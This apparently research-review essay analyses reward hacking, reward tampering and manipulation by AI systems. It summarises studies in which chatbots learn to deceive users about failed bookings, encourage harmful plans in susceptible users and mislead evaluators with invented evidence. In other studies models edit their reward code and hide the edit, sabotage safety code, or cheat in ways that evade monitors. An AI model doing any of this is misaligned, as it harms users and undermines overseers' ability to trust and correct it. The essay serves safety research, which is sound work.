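Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious or that its designers aren't responsible. One possible test is to change how the agent's actions affect the person. If the owner stops responding to compliments and the robot switches to making her feel guilty, its influence looks planned. Researchers have no agreed way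 to measure intent, but without this criterion, a robot that says something manipulative once while trying random actions would count as a manipulator.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she agrees to it and coercion when she doesn't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips and other emotional pressure can be manipulative even when they are not well hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see. On that definition, an owner who knows that her robot earns points for smiles is harder to manipulate, although its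 flattery might work on her just as well.

The last property is harm. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a view of how the person would have changed anyway, and of which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that picks maths exercises for students, which has an incentive to change what they believe and would be useless without one.

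Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require a false belief. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about recent crashes that really happened.

### Sorting the cases

The table applies these definitions to a robot that should do a household chore and whose reward includes its owner's smiles. It uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense of Amodei and colleagues. "Depends" marks cases where the answer depends on whether the owner herself is part of the reward process.

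| Case | Reward hacking | Reward tampering | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does the chore well and she smiles | No | No | No |
| It tells jokes and leaves the chore undone | Yes | Depends | No, if she can see what it is doing |
| It hides a broken cup | Yes | Depends | Yes, by deception |
| It flatters her | Yes, if this earns smiles that the work did not | Depends | Often, if she takes it as sincere |
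| It lowers her standards over months | Yes | Depends | Yes, if the pattern is systematic and she doesn't notice |
| It holds a photograph of a smile to the camera | Yes | Yes, of the inputs | No |
| It edits the smile detector's code | Yes | Yes, of the program | No |
| It gives her a drug that causes smiling | Yes | Depends | Yes, if secretly; coercion if she knows and objects |
| A comedy robot makes her laugh | No | No | No |

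The household robot and the comedy robot may tell exactly the same jokes. The jokes are a failure for the household robot because somebody wanted clean plates, but you can't tell that from the robot's behaviour or the person's smile.

The photograph and the drug both produce a smile signal without the agent doing any work, but only the drug affects the owner. A designer worried about people's autonomy would consider the drug much worse than the photograph, while one worried only about accurate rewards might treat them alike. Meta's "bye" replies are ordinary reward hacking, because the chatbot exploited a habit that users already had.

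Real cases can be harder to classify. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a program to grab a ball with a claw. The program learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it. The paper calls this reward hacking. It also resembles input tampering, because the claw kept the camera from showing whether the program had grabbed the ball. The supervisors ended up with a false belief, as they would if someone had deceived them, but the program could have learned the trick without representing the supervisors.

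### Whether the observer is part of the reward process

The smile detector is clearly part of the reward process and the plates are clearly part of the world, but the owner could be counted as either. Everitt and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical description of a task doesn't determine where this line falls, because it lists states, actions and rewards without marking any part of the world as the reward process. In their simulation, stepping on certain tiles is tampering only because the researchers chose to treat those tiles as the reward program's settings. A designer similarly has to choose whether to treat the owner as part of the reward process.

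If she is part of the process, her smile is meant to measure the state of the table, and cheering her up beside a pile of dirty plates is like holding a match to a thermometer. Telling her jokes, lowering her standards and drugging her then all count as tampering. The robot has tampered with an input if her smile goes straight into the reward, and with the feedback if her smile trains a reward model.

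Everitt and colleagues lean towards this view. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They count this as a present-day case of reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content.

On this view, the designer must keep the agent from controlling its observer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* draws the same contrast more generally, between ordinary reward hacking, which calls for a better-specified reward, and wireheading, which calls for systems that can't gain control of their reward signals.

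But a designer can't keep the robot from influencing a person the way they can keep it from editing a file. The robot influences its owner whenever it speaks to her, and some of that influence makes her a better judge. If it points out a stain she missed, she may smile less, but her smile will be a better guide to how clean the table is. The designer would have to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable, which is much harder than listing the code that the robot may not edit.

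If we instead treat the owner as part of the world, her smile is one of the outcomes that the reward counts, like a clear table, and the program scores it correctly however it came about. The jokes and the drug are then reward hacking, and the flaw is in the reward. The designer can reward smiles only when the table is clean, or subtract points for drugging anyone. An advantage of this view is that the comedy robot needs no special treatment. But each correction addresses only a method the designer thought of, so a penalty for drugging does nothing about a robot that gradually lowers its owner's standards.

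The choice also affects what a safety guarantee covers. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that, under stated assumptions, give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. These designs do not solve the separate problem of specifying a good reward. If drugging the owner counts as reward hacking rather than reward tampering, a robot could meet the guarantee and still drug her.

A reasonable way to decide is to ask why the designer values the smile. If the designer would stop caring about it on learning that it no longer reflected the state of the table, the smile is a measurement and the owner is part of the measurement process. Her amusement is part of the task if the designer wants it for its own sake. Many designers of household robots would value the smile for both reasons, but the combined reward covers both with a single term, w·h.

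Using the drug is wrong on either view, mainly because it replaces what the owner wants with something that suits the robot, rather than because it spoils a measurement or exposes a badly written reward.

### Overriding what a person wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, offer a way to describe this mathematically. They represent a person by two parts: R, a reward function that captures what she wants, and p, a "planner" that turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is how she acts in every situation:

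p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who sees only a person's behaviour, π, can't work out both what the person wants and how their planner turns those wants into actions, because any set of wants fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, since some of the simplest are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Ruling these out requires an assumption about what people want or how rational they are.

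In an appendix, they apply this to an AI that chooses once, either to leave a person alone or to take over and make her act as if she wanted something else, by means such as propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Her new behaviour then has at least two explanations. She may have new wants and be pursuing them sensibly, or she may want what she always did but have lost the ability to pursue it because of the AI.

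They express the second explanation in terms of regret, the gap between the best result available under R and the result she gets. An AI's action overrides her reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. Suppose the owner's best possible life scores 10 by her original wants. After the robot's intervention, she spends her days admiring it, which scores 2. Her regret is 8, so the robot has overridden her reward function. But if her new wants are really hers, her regret is zero. Someone therefore has to decide which wants count before applying the definition.

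Even an AI that tries to satisfy people's wants, with no reward for smiles, may gain by overriding them. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the wants it would install are the owner's true ones. These wants are so easy to satisfy that she would score 100 by them. If v is the score of her new behaviour by her original wants, then:

value of leaving her alone = 10

value of overriding her = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × v

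Overriding gives the higher total if v is above about 9.1. If she would spend her life admiring the robot, v is 2 and the total is about 3, so the AI leaves her alone. But the AI chooses which wants to install, so it can look for some that are very easy to satisfy and barely interfere with her original ones.

The example assumes that she was pursuing her original wants perfectly. If she procrastinates and reaches only 7 of the possible 10, the AI gains by taking control and making her reach 10. Under the definition, this isn't overriding, because it leaves no regret. Letting her go on procrastinating may be overriding, because the definition has no neutral starting point, so a failure to make her rational counts as an override. Most people would say the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge the problem and say their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

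### Which of a person's preferences should count

Armstrong and Mindermann's definition compares a person's life with one fixed set of wants. But people's wants change for many reasons, sometimes for the better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI should maximize when a person's preferences can change and the AI can influence them.

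Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the usual states and actions. θ includes anything that affects her judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and she can reward the same event differently depending on θ.

In their main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his reactions as they happen has a total of zero after the second step and a positive total from the third, so it converts him. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would want the AI never to do this, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to.

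Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two versions of the person. If the long-run average reward after changing the person is higher than the best average without changing them, influence becomes the best plan once the AI looks far enough ahead. The household robot that charmed its owner for two evenings and benefited from the twelfth evening onward fits the same pattern.

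They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to turn her into someone who is easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person at the start | The AI may lock in views she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve beyond that |
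| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, counting only the next reaction | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One version that the designer picks | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every version she could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Smiles read live from a person's face belong in the first row. Carroll and colleagues put TAMER, the method Knox and Stone used to train their agents, in the same row. They compare the usual way of training chatbots to the second row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

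Even the choice that seems safest, relying on the person's original wishes much as Hibbard's revised design does, can give the AI reason to change her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

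The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among these policies, the AI should pick one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version welcomes, but in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies.

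The numbers in Bob's example would also fit a case where he hates difficult music until he learns to love it, and many people would then want the AI to expose him to it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right answer, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found for behaviour, so a designer has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples, which show that each answer can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows what every version of the person wants and how its actions would change her. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. A further assumption, that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, is doubtful for a robot that has lived with its owner for years.

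### Alignment tampering

The agents described so far gain reward by what they do, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a way for a model to influence its own training without aiming at reward. Suppose a robot plays an advertising jingle when it cleans well but not when it cleans badly. The owner smiles at the clean table, but the training program has no record of what pleased her, so it reinforces the jingle too.

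A chatbot is vulnerable to this because developers often train it on raters' comparisons of its own replies. The model therefore helps determine what the raters see, and the ratings record which reply is better but not why. Hahm and colleagues define alignment tampering as a model influencing these comparisons so that they appear to favour an undesired behaviour, which training then strengthens.

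The researchers tested this by giving a small language model such a habit. They trained it to respond to requests containing the words "can you" with a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and a poor answer that didn't mention it the other half. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each request with the worst.

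In 41.2% of the pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12%, only the worse one did. With human raters instead of GPT-4.1, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on the pairs learned to favor the word, and scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such cases.

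Before training on these preferences, 19.4% of the model's answers to test requests mentioned AI. Afterwards, almost all of them did, under both standard training methods the team tried. Keeping the best-scoring of 16 answers, without further training, raised the rate from 20% to 60%. Answer quality also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen an improvement. The same selection method also amplified nine more worrying habits, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and talk of self-preservation.

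Selecting the best answers increases a habit only if the habit correlates with quality. Mentions of "AI" didn't increase when answers with and without the word were about equally good, but even a weak correlation raised them from 11% to 33.2%. They also rose when outside reward models that penalized the word replaced the original one, because the answers that mentioned it were still better.

Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model had slowed the spread of the habit by the fifth round, but it also slowed the gains in quality. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking kept the share of answers mentioning AI below 70%, but quality also improved less.

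Hahm and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, which they describe as a side effect of maximizing reward, and from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process to get more reward. Their model doesn't need either goal, or any awareness that it is in training. It lacks intent, one of Carroll, Chan and colleagues' four properties of manipulation. It also doesn't change the raters' standards, since they keep choosing the better answer. "Tampering" is therefore a misleading word for what the experiment shows. The case is closer to Meta's goodbyes, except that the link between "AI" and good answers came from the model's habits rather than the users'.

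Hahm and colleagues created that link on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Someone able to alter a model's training data could also create the link, for example to promote a product. This would not take much data, since in one test the habit spread when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it.

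## Whether trained systems learn to influence the people who rate them

Even if a reward favours influencing the person who gives it, a system may not learn to do so. Researchers have looked for three kinds of influence, which are easy to confuse. A system can exploit mistakes its raters already make, as the household robot does when it hides dirty plates from an owner who looks only at the table. It can work out which people are easiest to exploit and behave well with everyone else. Or it can change how a person judges from then on.

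Evidence from real people shows trained systems exploiting mistakes and habits that people already have, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes. The evidence that systems pick out vulnerable people and change people comes from simulations, where the researchers decide how the simulated people react.

### Early simulations of recommender systems

The oldest of these experiments are about recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated a recommender whose choices could alter users' interests or drive some users away. Such a program can become more accurate by learning about its audience or by changing its audience in ways that make it easier to predict.

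Whether the program changed its audience to its own advantage depended on the learning algorithm. An ordinary algorithm that improves only its next prediction isn't rewarded for making later users more predictable. Krueger and his co-authors then added an outer layer of training, which favoured the copies of the program that had done best over a longer period. Copies that had made their audience easier to predict did better, so the outer layer could select for that influence. A designer therefore can't rule out influence just by checking that the reward covers only the next click.

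*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first released by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2021, used simulated users with political opinions to study recommenders that plan for long-term engagement. A standard trial-and-error algorithm consistently learned to polarize these users with its early recommendations, because recommending posts that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably. The household robot similarly spent two evenings charming its owner to get more reward later.

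In both simulations, a program got more reward by changing the opinions of simulated people. These were simple models whose opinions shifted according to rules the researchers had written. The results show that learning algorithms can find this way of getting reward where it exists, but not how easily a real person's opinions would shift or how long the change would last.

### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

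Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on free ratings from its users instead of ratings from paid annotators. Testing this on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they used a second language model to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies.

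In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users. The team labelled especially well-rated conversations as positive examples and especially badly rated ones as negative examples, then trained the chatbot to produce more of the former and fewer of the latter. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations covered four situations:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
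|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
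| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Other models showed the same pattern, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the main model.

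In this first experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats because many people would rate honest advice higher. So Williams and colleagues split those users into two groups. One group's descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly. It also did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as the two groups differed in some way it could detect.

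An invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose users rate the chatbot out of ten. Susceptible users give it 9 for encouraging a harmful plan and 4 for urging caution, whereas everyone else gives it 2 and 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Urge caution with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the susceptible users | 8.02 |

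Targeting susceptible users raises the average by only a tenth of a point, but it adds five points to each conversation with one of them, and the chatbot learns from individual conversations. For a chatbot that couldn't tell the groups apart, encouraging everyone would raise the average only if more than about 55% of users were susceptible. But weak cues about who is susceptible don't always protect people. When the cues were weak, Zhang and colleagues' chatbot became more lenient with everyone.

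Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with such users. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. The scores often didn't change even when every user in training rewarded harm.

#### Attempts to prevent it

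Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up to three quarters of the data safety examples. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The four versions of this filter included one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. Filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York given the weather. This is harder to catch than a lie about a booking,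 which the user will eventually discover.

In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter did remove most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

More recent work describes the same problem with automatic monitors. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, though they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

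#### What the simulated users can show

The chatbot's switch from lying to discouraging a booking came from a new round of training, so the chatbot need not have planned anything. The switch may therefore not show intent, even though it resembles the change of tactics that Carroll, Chan and colleagues proposed as a sign of it.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. The chatbot nearly always justified encouraging a harmful plan as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. Occasionally it gave an openly harmful motive. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so the researchers don't treat it as proof of intent.

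The advice conversations come closest to changing a person. The chatbot affects whether an undecided user tries smoking, and a pleasant first experience improves the user's later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and each conversation lasted only two turns. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over up to ten turns because Krueger and others had suggested that manipulation would be worse over longer periods. Training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They think a better training method would make any manipulation more effective, but their experiment doesn't show this.

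Language models simulated both groups of users, following instructions about how to react, so the 2% figure does not estimate how many real people are susceptible. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. They expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because a chatbot usually has no information about who will rate its answers.

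### Wrong answers that convince real people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward model built from people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real evaluators to find out whether this training makes a model's answers more accurate or only makes them look more accurate.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators then judged whether the model was right. The reading task had 35 evaluators, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program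 and could run tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The reading task used two rewards in separate runs. One imitated human judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and the other came from votes on the Chatbot Arena website. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing a problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

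| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators made more errors on the reading questions than they would have by guessing at random.

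The trained models had learned specific ways to be convincing. Before RLHF, a model might begin an argument for a wrong answer by defending one choice and end it by defending the other. Afterwards, the models' arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, was more believable. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

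Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The same people judged answers from both models, so the difference was in the answers rather than in people's ability to judge them. The experiment shows models exploiting the limits of what people can check in a few minutes, although Wen and colleagues describe the result as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate.

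#### A partial replication that failed

The training itself had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, tried to build on the study's code and noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause seemed to be that the program cut off each passage after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages average about 5,000. For most questions, the model had not seen the part of the text with the answer.

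The reward model didn't have access to the passage either. Its input was a question, two possible answers and an argument, so it could reward the argument only for sounding right. When the model being trained can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both it and the reward model the full passages. This time, accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower than with full passages, though it no longer fell during training as it had in their replication of the original set-up. The missing text therefore matters a great deal but doesn't explain all of the original result.

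Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real supervisors, who rarely have time to check a long document. Both points are reasonable descriptions of some real training. But in their paper they had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either limitation. The omission matters because their main claim was that ordinary training produces misleading answers by accident.

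The critics give good reason to doubt that training with adequate information would have produced such misleading arguments. They did not rerun the human study, so they give no reason to doubt that the evaluators were fooled. The programming result is less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's limit, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. In Wen and colleagues' own comparison, models trained directly on correctness misled people much less often when their answers were wrong, which agrees with the repaired experiment.

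Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users, and he and his co-authors don't dispute that human feedback can reward misleading answers. They say this has already happened in real products trained on users' ratings. But they question how strong the effect is when paid annotators supply the ratings.

### From flattery to tampering

A system that has learned to flatter its raters might go on to interfere with its reward more directly. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a sequence of tasks in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The early tasks rewarded a language model for agreeing with a user's politics. Later ones rewarded it for flattering people and for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the final task, which was not used in training, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward.

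After the full sequence, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700. In seven of those cases, it also altered a test to hide the edit. A comparison model that had skipped the sequence never tampered in 100,000 attempts. The sequence made tampering more likely, but it remained very rare, and Williams and colleagues point out that it took a carefully designed series of lessons to produce it.

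Anthropic found a much broader effect in November 2025. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products, selecting ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to its training. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and when asked to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

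Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but not when it worked on longer tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the spread depends partly on whether the model has learned to treat cheating as a violation.

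*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* has since reported similar effects outside a company's own training. Olmo-7b, a small open model, became misaligned as it learned to cheat. Some of the models that learned about the cheats from documents misbehaved most often, but the most extreme examples of misbehavior came from models that learned about the cheats from their instructions.

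In both experiments, the models cheated automatic tests of their code rather than pleasing or influencing a person. Denison and colleagues directly studied the step from flattery to tampering and found it only rarely. The later experiments give stronger evidence that learning to cheat can spread, but they don't show that a chatbot rewarded for smiles would start interfering with its reward.

### Whether models learn to follow the grader

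Meta's chatbot could have learned to say "bye" without also learning that users were rating it. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to predict what will score well and does that, even in new situations, without having to find each trick by chance. This possibility bears on the doubt about whether trained agents pursue their reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "grader" for whatever process scores a model's output. The grader usually rewards what users want, so a model that follows the grader usually behaves exactly like one that serves its users. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want.

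They did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each party liked, not what AI models do, so that the model could not simply imitate an example. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used style A:

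gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − logit(rate when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The function logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It keeps rates near 0% or 100% comparable with rates in the middle, which have more room to change. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. Telling the model what the grader liked would have been easier, but in earlier trials some models recognized such statements as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

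To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

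Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 generally sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the size of the trend varied between sets. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little during training. This is evidence that training affected the model's response to the grader in particular, rather than making it react more strongly to everything in the documents.

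Another test gave the model a choice between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The gap widened from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logit scale. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Its honesty in the other condition may therefore have depended on believing that honesty would score well.

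Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

Højmark and colleagues also review signs of the same tendency in other companies' models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's internal monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation was helping it score well.

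These results concern models in training, mostly on programming tasks. Safety training could change the results, and the documents for the different parties may have differed in a way the researchers did not notice. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the method may have been unable to detect it in that model.

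The difference could also come from how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as trying to earn reward. Saying "bye" may earn hearts in a chat but won't help a model pass a programming test, whereas working out what the grader wants can help with both. If a fixed amount of training covers 100 kinds of task instead of 10, each narrow trick gets about a tenth as much practice, while the general strategy gets as much as before.

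An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the same idea. In it, reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough. Neither result shows how much variety a real model needs before this happens. But they do imply that adding more kinds of task, a common remedy for narrow tricks, might encourage the general strategy.

In Højmark and colleagues' test, users and the grader are separate, so a model can please one at the other's expense. With a reward based on hearts or smiles, the user is also the grader. A model that had learned to follow its grader would then try to get good reactions from the user, which may require something different from what she wants. The o3 experiments did not test whether a model would change the user to get those reactions.

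## Treating the reaction as evidence about the task

An agent can learn from a person's reactions without earning reward from them. If the owner smiles when the household robot loads a plate, the robot can take the smile as a sign that she wants her plates in the dishwasher. Its reward comes from doing what she wants, and the smile only helps it work out what that is. This is closer to how people use praise, since Ho and colleagues found that teachers mostly use praise to communicate.

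### One smile, two updates

Suppose the owner has bought new plates, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants them washed in the dishwasher or by hand. It puts one in the dishwasher while she watches, and she smiles.

A robot that learns from the combined reward keeps an estimate of the return from each action. After acting, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (r + γ × value of next state − old estimate)

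Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and r includes w·h, the term for the smile. With α at 0.1 and w at 2, the smile adds 0.2 to the robot's estimate for loading a plate. A smile after a joke would add the same 0.2 to its estimate for telling jokes.

A robot that treats the smile as evidence uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

new probability = P × a ÷ (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

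P is the probability, before the smile, that she wants the plates in the dishwasher. If she does, she smiles with probability a, and if she prefers hand washing, she smiles with probability b. Suppose P is 50%, a is 60% and b is 20%. b is above zero because she sometimes smiles for unrelated reasons. The smile then raises the probability that she wants the dishwasher to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. If she hadn't smiled, it would have fallen to 33%.

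A second smile under the same conditions raises the probability from 75% to 90%. Each later smile raises it by less, because it can't go above 100%. In the combined reward, by contrast, the hundredth smile adds as many points as the first.

### Praise as a verdict on the last action

Several algorithms already use reactions as information. Their designers mainly wanted agents to learn faster, and the experiments don't test whether an agent would try to influence its trainer.

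Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, the method behind their later experiments on positive circuits. A TAMER agent learns to predict the feedback its trainer would give for each action in each state. When the trainer reacts, the agent corrects its prediction to better match the reaction. It ignores silence, because the trainer may have stopped watching. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

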